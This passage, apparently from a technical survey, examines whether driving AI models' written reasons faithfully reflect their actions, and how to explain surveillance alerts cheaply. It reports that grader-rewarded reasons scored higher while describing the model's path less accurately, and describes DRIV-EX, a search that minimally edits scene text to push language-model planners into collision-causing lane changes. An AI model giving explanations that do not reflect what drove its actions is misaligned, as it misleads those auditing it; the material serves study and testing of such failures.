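AutoVLA's reasons are much longer, with up to 700 tokens in the training examples. In the time it takes to write a reason, the model could make almost nine more decisions without text, enough to remove eight objects one at a time and measure the effect of each. Zhou and colleagues reduced the average runtime by 66.8% with further training that penalises long reasons. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) gives the times as 3.95 seconds before this training and 1.31 seconds after. The model is faster partly because it skips the reason in simple scenes. An empty road with a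 mailbox may count as simple, and if the car braked there, it would leave no written explanation.

Fu and colleagues don't report ORION's latency, but *Orion-Lite* (2026) lets us estimate the language model's share of it. *Orion-Lite* replaces the language model with a small network that writes no text. This made that part 150 times faster and the whole system three times faster, so the language model must have accounted for about two-thirds of the original latency.

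Orion-Lite also drives slightly better than ORION, with a driving score 2.9 points higher. The text is therefore not necessary for good driving, at least when the small network learns from a model that was trained to write it. NVIDIA reports that in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained without reasons. Given Orion-Lite's result, this improvement may come from what the model learned by training on reasons, rather than from the sentence it writes while driving.

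### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the text. They let a model write its reason, edited the text, and had the same model compute a path from the edited text. The images, random seed and all other inputs stayed the same.

The study used five edits. Two remove the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three change the decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a sentence from another scene.

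Any change of wording may disturb the path a little, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning. For each scene, the effect of an edit is

effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase,

where the shift is the average distance between the new path and the path from the unedited reason. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

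The tests covered 799 scenes from DriveLM, a driving dataset with question-and-answer text, and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the camera effect, calculated from the published averages.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Sentence from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
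| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three changed decisions. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three, but the largest effect was less than a fifth of the camera effect.

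The comparison between changing a reason and deleting it is not entirely fair for AutoVLA and ORION. In the Alpamayo models, the changed decision replaces the whole one-sentence reason. Manalu and colleagues changed only the block that justifies the action in AutoVLA, and only the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION, so the rest of the text could still support the original decision. Deleting AutoVLA's text also creates an unusual input, because the model learned to write either a full reason or a short template stating that no reason is needed. Inserting that template would be a better test of whether AutoVLA depends on the reason.

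Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but substituting a false reason moved the path by up to 0.64 metres on average. The original text was therefore mostly unnecessary, presumably because the action decoder could get the same information from the images, but a different text could still change the path. Redundant components show the same difference between necessity and sufficiency.

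### How much should a path follow the text?

A model isn't necessarily flawed if its written reason affects its driving much less than the cameras do. Suppose a truck blocks the right side of the lane and an engineer changes the reason from "nudge left" to "nudge right". A model that steered according to the text would hit the truck. And blanking the cameras removes every road user and lane marking at once, so even an important sentence could have a much smaller effect.

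The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. A sideways shift of that size would be more than half the width of a typical lane, while a shift along the road would change the average speed over 6.4 seconds by only 0.33 m/s. The distance measure combines both directions, so the result doesn't show whether the false text would have been dangerous.

A fairer test would use scenes where both decisions are reasonable, such as an obstacle that the car can pass on either side. If the path still did not follow the text in those scenes, safety could not explain the mismatch.

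The text can also correctly name the cause of the model's action without affecting that action. If a pedestrian makes the model both brake and write "pedestrian", editing the word may not change the path, even though the explanation is correct. Editing the text therefore tests whether the path depends on the text, but can't show whether it depends on the pedestrian.

Jeon and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the wording has little influence. When the model generated six paths from one shared reason instead of writing a new reason for each, the distance between the best path and the human driver's rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres. But the separately written reasons often overlapped, so this comparison varied the text much less than the deliberate edits did.

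### Training the reason to match the path

Further training may strengthen the connection. Manalu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Alpamayo models to reinforcement learning, which only Alpamayo-1.5 received. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.60 metres and Alpamayo-R1's by 0.10 metres. However, Jeon and colleagues list other additions in Alpamayo-1.5, including reasoning that accounts for navigation instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

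*Alpamayo-R1* reports the effect of such training on a 0.5-billion-parameter version. A rule-based check converts the path into simple movements and scores the text 1 if it states matching changes of speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the average score was 0.62. Rewarding the model only for the quality of its reasons, as graded by another AI model, raised the grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the average score to 0.53. Adding a reward for reasons that match the path raised the average score to 0.85.

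A grader can therefore rate the reasons higher even as they describe the model's own path less accurately. Even a reason that matches the path perfectly may not name what caused it. For example, "Slow down for the pedestrian" scores 1 whenever the path slows down, even if the model is reacting to a mailbox.

### Removing the object named in the reason

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object the model had named, then had the model write a new reason and compute a new path. They chose an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, which could reveal the missing object. Five people rated its edits at 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 and 3.65 for two alternatives. The final test set contained 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

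In these tests, the new reasons no longer described the removed object as present or relevant. This is the best evidence in favour of written reasons, because it shows that the models don't just repeat stock phrases about objects that aren't there. A passenger can read a written reason without training, and an engineer can use it to choose which object to test first.

But a model could pass this test by naming any visible object, even one that does not affect its driving. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The path stayed almost the same, so at least one of the stated directions was wrong. Either the truck had little effect on the original path, or the other vehicle was enough to produce a similar one. The study does not report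 how often such mismatches occur or how much the path shifts on average after removal, so it is unclear how typical this example is.

### Left or right

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that requires no edits. They selected cases where the written reason included a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
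|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

ORION's reasons included a direction too rarely to give a useful result. The Alpamayo models' reasons predicted the side about as well as a coin toss would.

The endpoint is a poor measure of a nudge, though. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset, so the car may have moved left and returned before the path ends. The road may also curve. At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, and a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres would carry it about 4 metres to one side over that distance. A half-metre nudge the other way would still leave the endpoint on the same side. The Alpamayo results may therefore reflect the shape of the road more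 than false reasons.

Another possible explanation for AutoVLA's high agreement is that the navigation instruction it receives, such as "Turn Left", determines both the text and the path. This would also fit the finding that editing the stated decision had little effect on AutoVLA. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to edited decisions but did no better than chance on direction, so the agreement and editing tests can't replace each other.

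An engineer could insert "nudge left" and then "nudge right" into the model's reason for the same scene, keep the random starting numbers the same, and subtract one path from the other. This would largely cancel the effect of the road's bend, and the sign of the difference would show whether the text steers the car in the stated direction. Manalu and colleagues already computed paths after changing the decisions in the reasons, but they report only how far these paths moved.

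They also cite researchers who warn that neither a model's failure to mention an influential factor nor its success on a single measure is enough to show whether its reasoning is faithful. The same caution applies to the direction check.

### Checking the stated cause

A partial re-run could test, while the car is driving, whether the object named in Alpamayo's reason affected its path. After the model produces a path, the software would find the image tokens that show the object, hide their keys and values from the action decoder, and run only the decoder again from the same random numbers. In NVIDIA's timings, the decoder takes 8.75 ms with five refinement steps, so the re-run would add about 9% to a 99 ms decision. If the path changes more than it does after hiding the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image, the object probably mattered. If the path doesn't change, the result is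 inconclusive, because the vision-language model has already passed information about the object to later tokens, including those of the reason.

A probe would be even faster. Like a trained explainer, it could learn from complete removals in recorded scenes. It would use the original activations to predict how much the planned speed or sideways position would change without the named object. The car would show "stopping for the pedestrian" only if the probe predicted a substantially higher planned speed without the pedestrian. The 157 removals for Alpamayo-1.5 could serve as a first test set, but they are far too few to train a probe on activations with thousands of numbers.

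## Checking a fast explanation against a slower one

Engineers have to score a probe's predictions of the effect of removing an object against real removals before they can trust it. If F is the fast method's estimate, R is the reference's estimate and T is the true effect, then the fast method's total error, F − T, is its difference from the reference, F − R, plus the reference's own error, R − T. Many common scores measure only F − R.

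### Scoring an explanation

Deletion and insertion curves test an explanation directly on the model. Suppose a planner's braking score is 7, of which a pedestrian contributes 5, the lead car 2 and a tree 0. We remove the objects in the explanation's order of importance and record the score after each removal. If the explanation ranks the pedestrian first and the tree last, the scores are 7, 2, 0, 0. If it ranks the car first and the pedestrian second, they are 7, 5, 0, 0. The areas under these deletion curves are 0.26 and 0.40 of the maximum, and lower is better. An insertion curve starts from the empty scene and adds the objects in the same order. The areas are then 0.74 and 0.60, and higher is better. A random order averages 0.5 on both curves in this example, but not on real models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) therefore reports how much better each explanation scores than a random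 order on the same image.

Because these curves need no reference explanation, they can reveal errors in the reference as well as in the fast method. They can also reveal some ranking errors caused by redundancy. If either of two cars is enough to force a stop, an explanation that gives both a score of zero may rank a tree between them, and the braking score then stays high for one extra removal. But the curves depend only on the order of the objects, not on the size of each effect.

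Deletion and insertion scores also depend on what replaces the removed parts of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared attribution methods on a vision transformer using nine fill-ins, and found deletion too dependent on the fill-in to be reliable and insertion only slightly more stable. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages over black, average-coloured and blurred fill-ins, which makes the result less arbitrary but hides any differences between their results.

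The total area under a curve can also hide differences. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), a new masking method had the better area under both curves, but the older method of covering one region at a time did better for roughly the first 20% of pixels. Those first pixels matter most to someone looking for the main cause of braking.

Rank correlation compares the fast method's order with the reference's order. Spearman's version is

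1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an object's two ranks and n is the number of objects. With five objects, swapping the top two gives 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two, although only the first mistake matters to an investigator. With fifty objects, a method could drop the main cause from first to tenth place, keep everything else in order and still score 0.996. Rank correlation measures F − R alone.

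Agreement on the top cause avoids this problem by counting how often both methods name the same object. It also measures only F − R, and the score means little without a baseline, such as the score from always naming the lead car. Near-ties can make a fast method look worse than it is. If removing the car changes the planned speed by 2.00 m/s and removing the pedestrian changes it by 1.98 m/s, a fast method that names the pedestrian gets no credit. Reporting the difference in effect, here 0.02 m/s, would show that the mistake is harmless.

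Engineers can measure the fast method's whole error, F − T, by planting a cause, because they then know the right answer. Suppose they train a planner to brake for mailboxes, as in Guo and colleagues' mock planner, and test it on 100 frames. If the reference identifies the mailbox as the cause in 80 frames and the fast method does so in 72, most of the fast method's 28 misses probably come from the reference. Comparing the fast method only with the reference would not reveal those misses.

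Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, planted cues that the model had no chance to learn. They trained a classifier normally, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every image with a particular label only at test time. A faithful explanation should ignore the pixel, but several methods marked it as important. Across their tests, the methods that made this error included SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. An unfamiliar pixel can still disturb a network slightly, so the test should include a run without the pixel to confirm that the output stays the same.

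### Painting objects out of Alpamayo 1's view

Nobody knows the true causes of a real driving VLA's outputs, so the reference has to come from interventions. In July 2026, *What Do They See?* reported such a reference for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. For each of 210 nuScenes scenes, the researchers chose the front-camera image with the most visible objects. They then used an image generator to remove one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background, producing 3,062 edited images, about 15 per scene.

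Because Alpamayo 1 computes each path from random starting numbers, the researchers sampled several paths per image, averaged them, and measured how far the average path moved when an object disappeared.

| Object removed | Number | Mean shift over the path | Middle half of the shifts | Mean shift at the path's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 0.09–0.76 m | 1.89 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0.12–1.00 m | 1.45 m |
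| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 0.09–0.70 m | 1.42 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 0.07–0.62 m | 1.40 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 0.06–0.64 m | 1.32 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 0.06–0.57 m | 1.02 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.05–0.39 m | 0.98 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 0.03–0.32 m | 0.76 m |
| Rarer types together | 66 | 0.40 m | 0.13–0.58 m | 1.15 m |

One reassuring result is that traffic lights had more effect than cars, although the lights take up little of the image. Among the 119 lights whose colour the researchers could determine, removing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one.

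Other results make less sense. Fire hydrants came second, though there were only 17 of them, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Buses had the largest effect in their scene in 19.1% of their appearances and trucks in 16.4%, but people in only 7.9%, traffic lights in 7.7% and cars in 5.0%. An object picked at random would come first about 6.9% of the time (210 of 3,062), so people and traffic lights barely beat chance. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, about what chance would produce.

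When the whole experiment was repeated with three random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there, and only 14.6% kept their exact rank. Over all objects, the rank varied by 4.7 places on average. Random rankings of 15 objects would vary by about 7 places, so the measured rankings contain information. But an investigator who ran the removals twice could easily get a different main cause each time.

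*What Do They See?* concludes that the model rarely relies on a single object, but sampling noise could also make the order of objects unstable. If individual paths have a standard deviation of 1 metre and the researchers average six of them, each average has a standard error of 0.41 metres. The difference between two independent averages then has a standard error of 0.58 metres, which is more than the mean effect of removing a car. The order would change from run to run even if every object's true effect stayed the same. Sampling many more paths per image would show which explanation is right.

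The study also gave Alpamayo 1 unusual input, a single still image from the front camera with all the other cameras blanked. The image could not show how fast other vehicles were moving, and nothing behind or beside the car could affect the path. Choosing the image with the most objects also favours crowded scenes, where several objects may give the same reason to stop.

The researchers used the same removals to test a signal that takes less compute to obtain, the change in the language model's last activation before the action decoder. For each removal, they recorded whether this change was above its median, and whether the change in the path's error relative to the human driver was above its median. The two results matched in about 66% of cases, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated signals. In 16.9% of cases, the activation changed little but the error changed a lot. A probe on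 that activation alone would probably miss many of these cases, because the decoder can also attend directly to the image tokens.

### How noise in the reference limits the comparison

If a reference changes from run to run, even a perfect fast method will disagree with it. Write one run of the reference as s + e, where s is the stable effect of each object and e is random noise. The reference's reliability is

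reliability = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e)),

which is also the expected correlation between two independent runs. A perfect, noise-free method would output s, and its correlation with one run would be the square root of the reliability. If two runs correlate at 0.5, for example, the perfect method reaches only 0.71.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this limit to models that predict human ratings. When the predictions are noisy too, the limit becomes approximately

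√(reliability of the reference × reliability of the fast method).

A fast method exactly as noisy as the reference can therefore reach a correlation of only 0.5 with it, the same as between two runs of the reference. A less noisy method can reach up to 0.71. A correlation above 0.71 would suggest that the two methods share noise, perhaps because they used the same random seeds.

Averaging several runs raises the highest correlation that a perfect method could reach. If a single run has reliability r, the average of n runs has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Starting from 0.5, three runs give 0.75 and nine runs give 0.90, so a perfect method could reach correlations of 0.87 and 0.95. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a split-half method for estimating reliability, which divides the runs into two equal groups, correlates the two averages, and corrects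 for the extra noise in each half. A correlation of 0.6 between halves means a reliability of 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75 for the full set. Repeating this with different random splits gives a steadier estimate.

There is no equally simple formula for agreement on the top three objects, so a study should publish both the fast method's score and the agreement between repeated runs of the reference. If a probe shared 40% of its top three with one run of complete removals on Alpamayo 1, this would not show that the probe is poor, because repeated runs of complete removals agree with each other about as little. Inconsistency in the reference can't explain the moderate rank correlation of Ye and colleagues' explanation head, because its reference is an exact calculation.

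A highly reliable reference can still be wrong. If the image generator always left a removed car's shadow on the road, every run would contain the same error. Repeated runs reveal only the random part of R − T.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Two references can give different results even without noise if they use different interventions. Suppose a planner adds the outputs of two components and brakes when the total is above zero. On an empty road each component outputs −0.5, and with a pedestrian ahead each outputs 1.

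| Scene and intervention | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, unmodified | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Empty road, component 1 patched from the pedestrian scene | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Empty road, component 1 set to zero | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Pedestrian, unmodified | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Pedestrian, component 1 set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Pedestrian, component 1 patched from the empty road | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

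Each component is therefore sufficient to make the car brake, but neither is necessary. Patching in the opposite direction, from the empty road into the pedestrian scene, also leaves the decision unchanged.

The numbers come from a proof in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026). If a component's output a counts towards the decision with weight w, patching changes the total by w × (a in the other scene − a in this scene), whereas ablation changes it by −w × (a in this scene). On the empty road, these are 1.5 and 0.5. Neither change limits the size of the other, so a component can have a large effect under one intervention and almost none under the other. This example has no later layers, so a common explanation for such a mismatch, that later layers compensate for the ablated part, does not apply. These formulas are exact only when the components'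 contributions add up. In a real transformer, ablating an attention head also changes the input to the feed-forward module after it.

A fast method should therefore be compared with the intervention it is meant to estimate. An attribution patching estimate could match the 1.5 exactly and still look three times too high when compared with an ablation result.

The location of the patch also matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as water behind a bird. They removed the cue from the image, recorded the activations, and copied these into the original run at the cue's location, one layer at a time. Patching early layers undid most of the cue's effect. From a median depth of 57 to 66% of the network, patching no longer did so, although removing the cue from the image still changed the output.

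In a 12-layer vision transformer, a cue's influence would have spread to other parts of the network by about layer 7. If an engineer patches only a van's image tokens at layer 9 of a planner and finds no effect, the van may still be the reason the car brakes.

### Comparing with a change of equal size

An ablation may also do damage simply because it is a large change at a sensitive point in the network. Kousar and Zia published a control for this in November 2026 in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced a block's output with its average over 256 images, then repeated the test with the values of that change shuffled. For example, if the ablation changes three numbers by (3, −1, 0), the shuffled version might change them by (0, 3, −1). Both changes have the same size and enter at the same place, but only the first removes what the block computed.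 If the ablation lowered a planned speed by 1.5 m/s and shuffled changes lowered it by 1.4 m/s on average, only 0.1 m/s would depend on the block's content.

Kousar and Zia ran the test on 50,000 photographs with MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers. In the smallest version, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but shuffled changes to the same block lowered it by 1.29 points. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the difference between ablation and shuffling was indistinguishable from zero. A standard analysis would have ranked the block with the most damaging ablation as the most important in the model, but it may only be in the most fragile position.

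Ordinary transformers gave a different result. In DeiT-Small, ablation did significantly more damage than shuffling in five of twelve layers, by up to 4.2 points. In two other layers, shuffling did more damage. The gap was largest in the first layer, where shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points and ablation a drop of 1.4, possibly because shuffling can put large values where the network normally has small ones. A second control avoids this by keeping each number in place and flipping some of the signs. Kousar and Zia also averaged over ten shuffles, because single shuffles had sometimes produced apparent content effects that later disappeared.

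A block can pass a single-block test and still compute something useful. Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision at once lowered the score by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes of the same size to all six lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the shuffling kept the changes aligned across blocks.

Each shuffle takes one more forward pass. Ten shuffles for each of the 156 components in the mid-sized image transformer would take 1,560 passes, or just under two minutes per frame at 69 milliseconds a pass. That is fast enough for an offline reference.

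Painted-out objects need a similar control. In the Alpamayo 1 study, the most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential covered 13,932. Each shift is measured between an edited image and an unedited one, so it includes any effect of the repainting. Buses may lead the table partly because removing one repaints so much of the image. Repainting an equally large area of road or wall, without removing anything, would show how much of the shift comes from the editing.

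### DRIV-EX

Removing an object is often a bigger change than the one an investigator wants to study. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) instead searched for the smallest change to a scene description that makes a planner choose a different manoeuvre. The planners were language models that used a text list of the speeds, positions and types of nearby vehicles on a motorway to decide whether to keep or change lanes.

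In each round of the search, a backward pass computes how to shift the numerical representation of the text to make the other decision more likely. A second language model then rewrites the description. It is guided towards both the shifted representation and the original text so that the result stays readable and close to the real scene. After 15 rounds, the method returns the version closest to the original among those that changed the decision.

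Cardiel and colleagues used this to turn safe decisions into dangerous ones. In one scene, they raised the car's own speed from 91 to 97 km/h and lowered the speed of a car alongside from 98 to 93 km/h. The planner then changed lanes and caused a collision. A search counted as a success if it changed the decision and kept the description valid and similar to the original. The success rate was 61.3% for the planner based on Llama 3 (compared with 49.3% for the best competing method), 69.4% for Mistral (compared with 42.9%) and 34.4% for Qwen2.5 (compared with 30.0%).

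DRIV-EX was also tested on planted causes. One planner was trained on data in which the type of its own vehicle, car or truck, revealed the correct lane change. DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 89.5% of successful cases and each unrelated item in 8.0% on average. With a subtler cue, the last digit of other vehicles' speeds, it changed the cue in 52.9% of cases and unrelated items in 5.3%. The search therefore finds real causes far more often than chance but can miss a subtle one.

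In the ordinary Llama 3 planner, the search pointed to the car's sideways velocity. Retraining without sideways velocity and acceleration reduced collisions only from 753 to 736 on 24,000 test scenes, a difference that could easily come from randomness in training.

DRIV-EX is far too slow to run in a moving car. Cardiel and colleagues plot runtimes of up to about 1,200 seconds per scene for it and its competitors, and their tests and tuning took 5,000 hours on data-centre graphics cards. The method also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, because even with only three options for each editable token, an average scene has 270 billion combinations, too many to check. The search needs the model's gradients and cannot add or delete tokens. It also works only on text, so it cannot yet provide a reference for a planner that uses cameras.

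### What a fair comparison has to report

A comparison of speed and fidelity should run both methods on the same hardware, with the same batch size and model version. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does part of this for image classifiers by running all methods on one type of graphics card and reporting inference time alongside deletion and insertion scores. For a car, the study should time each method on single frames with the planner running, and report the average time, 95th-percentile time and peak memory.

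A study that reports a fidelity score should also report how closely repeated runs of the reference agree on the same frames. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a correlation of 0.6 reflects a poor fast method or a noisy reference. The study should also state which intervention the reference uses and what replaces anything it removes.

Rare scenes need a separate score. Suppose a test has 990 ordinary frames and 10 with an unusual cause, and the fast method is right in 95% of the ordinary frames but only 20% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 94%, which hides the failures that matter most in an accident investigation. Ten unusual frames are also too few to show with 95% confidence that a method fails in less than about 5% of such cases. That requires roughly 60 independent unusual frames with no errors.

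## Explaining alerts in video surveillance

A person usually reviews a surveillance alert before anyone acts on it, so delay matters less than in a car. Total computation per camera is often the tighter limit, since one computer may have to process a hundred video streams day and night. Almost all of this video shows nothing unusual, so explaining every frame would waste most of the computation.

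Mistakes in surveillance also harm different people than mistakes in driving do. A planner that brakes for a mailbox puts the people in and around the car at risk, whereas a false surveillance alert may lead a guard to stop someone who has done nothing wrong and who will probably never see the explanation.

Many of these systems perform video anomaly detection. They score each frame or short clip by how unusual it is and raise an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Others match people, either by comparing two face images (face verification) or by looking for the same person in footage from other cameras (person re-identification).

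### Explaining only the alerts

The obvious way to save computation is to score every frame with a fast detector and explain only the alerts. The expected cost per frame is then

c_cheap + p × c_exact,

where c_cheap is the computing time for scoring a frame, c_exact is the time for a full explanation, and p is the share of frames that trigger one.

The time to detect an anomaly and the time to explain it both vary widely. *Strictly Causal Streaming Video Anomaly Detection with a Theoretically-Grounded State-Space Core* (2026) reports 0.7 to 0.8 ms per frame on a laptop chip, though its detector is a state-space model, not a transformer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) timed explanations for image classifiers, including vision transformers. Gradient-based methods took 21 to 40 ms per image, while occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time, took 11 seconds.

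Suppose, using invented values, that 100 cameras each record 10 frames a second and raise one alert an hour. Scoring a frame takes 2 ms, and an explanation takes 3 seconds. The system then scores 3.6 million frames an hour and explains the 100 that raised alerts.

| What gets explained | p | Cost per frame | Graphics cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alert once | 1 in 36,000 | 2.08 ms | 3 |
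| 1% of all frames | 0.01 | 32 ms | 32 |
| Every frame | 1 | 3,002 ms | 3,002 |

The result depends heavily on whether each frame or each event counts as an alert. A 20-second fight puts 200 frames above the threshold. Explaining every frame would take ten minutes, whereas explaining the fight once takes 3 seconds. *LATERN* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) groups frames into coherent intervals and produces one explanation per event.

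Selective explanations also reserve the slow method for some inputs, those where the fast explanation looks unreliable. Here the detector's score determines which frames are explained instead, and ordinary frames get no explanation.

### Forty alerts at once

The average computing load does not show what happens during a burst of alerts. In the example, scoring uses two of the three cards, leaving one for explanations. In a normal hour, that card is busy for only 300 of the 3,600 seconds.

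Suppose lightning makes 40 cameras raise an alert at the same moment. The card takes 120 seconds to explain them all, and an explanation arrives after about a minute on average. If the storm continues and each camera raises a new alert every minute, the card can explain only half of them, so the queue grows by 20 alerts a minute. After ten minutes, a new alert has to wait ten minutes for its explanation.

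Whether this matters depends on how many operators review the alerts. One operator who spends 30 seconds on each alert needs 20 minutes for the original 40, so nearly every explanation will be ready in time. Ten operators would review 20 alerts a minute, which is as fast as the card can explain them. With more than ten, operators would have to wait for explanations.

The system can shorten the queue by explaining the highest scores first, or by treating simultaneous alerts from neighbouring cameras as one event. It could also show a gradient estimate immediately and replace it when the slower explanation arrives. At 30 ms each, 40 estimates take 1.2 seconds. Scoring needs its own cards, because a burst of explanations could otherwise delay the detection of a new event.

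### A detector that writes captions

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cerberus*, measured a system that uses this division of labour. It works in four steps:

1. A simple comparison of consecutive frames discards frames without motion.
2. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, compares each remaining frame with rules for normal behaviour in that scene and with 339 general action labels.
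3. If the frame looks suspicious, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters writes a caption.
4. A text model compares the caption with the same rules and labels and makes the final decision.

The score is the sum of the similarities of the normal rules among the five closest texts, minus the sum for the action labels among them. In an invented example, two rules with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 and three labels with similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 give a score of 1.1 − 1.9 = −0.8. A frame is anomalous if its score is below the threshold.

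On ShanghaiTech, a dataset of campus scenes, the published running times imply about 9 ms for the filter and 290 ms for the captioning stage. When anomalies make up 1% of frames, about 1.7% of frames reach that stage, so the formula gives 9 + 0.017 × 290 = 14 ms per frame. This matches the reported speed of 72 frames a second.

Across four datasets, Cerberus averaged 57.7 frames a second when 1% of frames were anomalous and 24.0 when 5% were. On the original datasets, where 17 to 75% of frames are anomalous, it processed only 4.7. A slower system that describes every frame and then checks the description with a language model processed 0.38. The reported "97.2% accuracy" is Cerberus's AUC as a percentage of the slower system's. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous frame as more unusual than a random normal one.

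The speed may not carry over to busy cameras. Zheng and colleagues created the test with 1% anomalies by duplicating normal frames. Their running times imply that about a third of the normal frames in the original ShanghaiTech sample reached the captioning stage, but only about 0.7% in the enlarged one. This may be because the motion filter immediately drops exact copies of the previous frame. If a third of the normal frames still reached captioning, the speed would fall from 72 to about 9 frames a second, less than one camera in the earlier example produces. Footage of an empty corridor at night would be much easier to process, since most of its frames really are static.

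One clear advantage of the captions as explanations is that the final decision depends on them. An engineer can delete a phrase from a caption and recompute the score without rerunning the vision-language model. But this only shows which words affected the last step. A caption can still misdescribe the scene, and the paper does not score the captions' quality or test them by intervening on the video.

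Other systems save computation in similar ways. *MoG-VLM* (2026) analyses many frames together only around moments with high anomaly scores. *SlowFastVAD* (2025) pairs a simple detector with a vision-language model, because running the larger model on every frame is impractical for public safety surveillance.

### Events that never trigger an alert

A system that explains only its alerts gives no explanation for the events it misses. Cerberus detected 48% of the anomalous frames on ShanghaiTech and 41% on a harder dataset, NWPU Campus. These percentages are per frame, so an event that lasts several seconds may trigger an alert even if the system misses half of its frames.

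The filter kept over 95% of the anomalous frames on ShanghaiTech. Most of the missed frames therefore got a caption, but the last step classified them as normal. Storing the captions of frames classified as normal would at least let investigators search them after an incident.

Looking only at alerts can also hide a shortcut. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, cite earlier work which found that detectors use a scene's background as a cue for anomalies. Suppose a detector has learned to associate violence with dark car parks, so it catches fights there but misses one in a bright lobby. The explanations for the car park alerts might well highlight the fighters, and there would be no explanation for the lobby fight because it triggered no alert.

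Explaining random frames is unlikely to uncover missed events. Suppose the system misses one 30-second event a day across the 100 cameras. Only one in 288,000 camera-seconds would then show a missed event. With one random check per camera per hour, a check would catch such an event about once every 120 days, and a person would still have to recognise it. Incident reports, emergency calls and staged events are much better sources of missed events.

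A missed event also needs a different kind of intervention. We can put the people from the lobby in front of a different background and see whether the score rises. This is more useful than removing them, because the score is already close to zero and can hardly fall. Changing the background is the image equivalent of patching from a contrasting input.

### Heat maps from anonymised video

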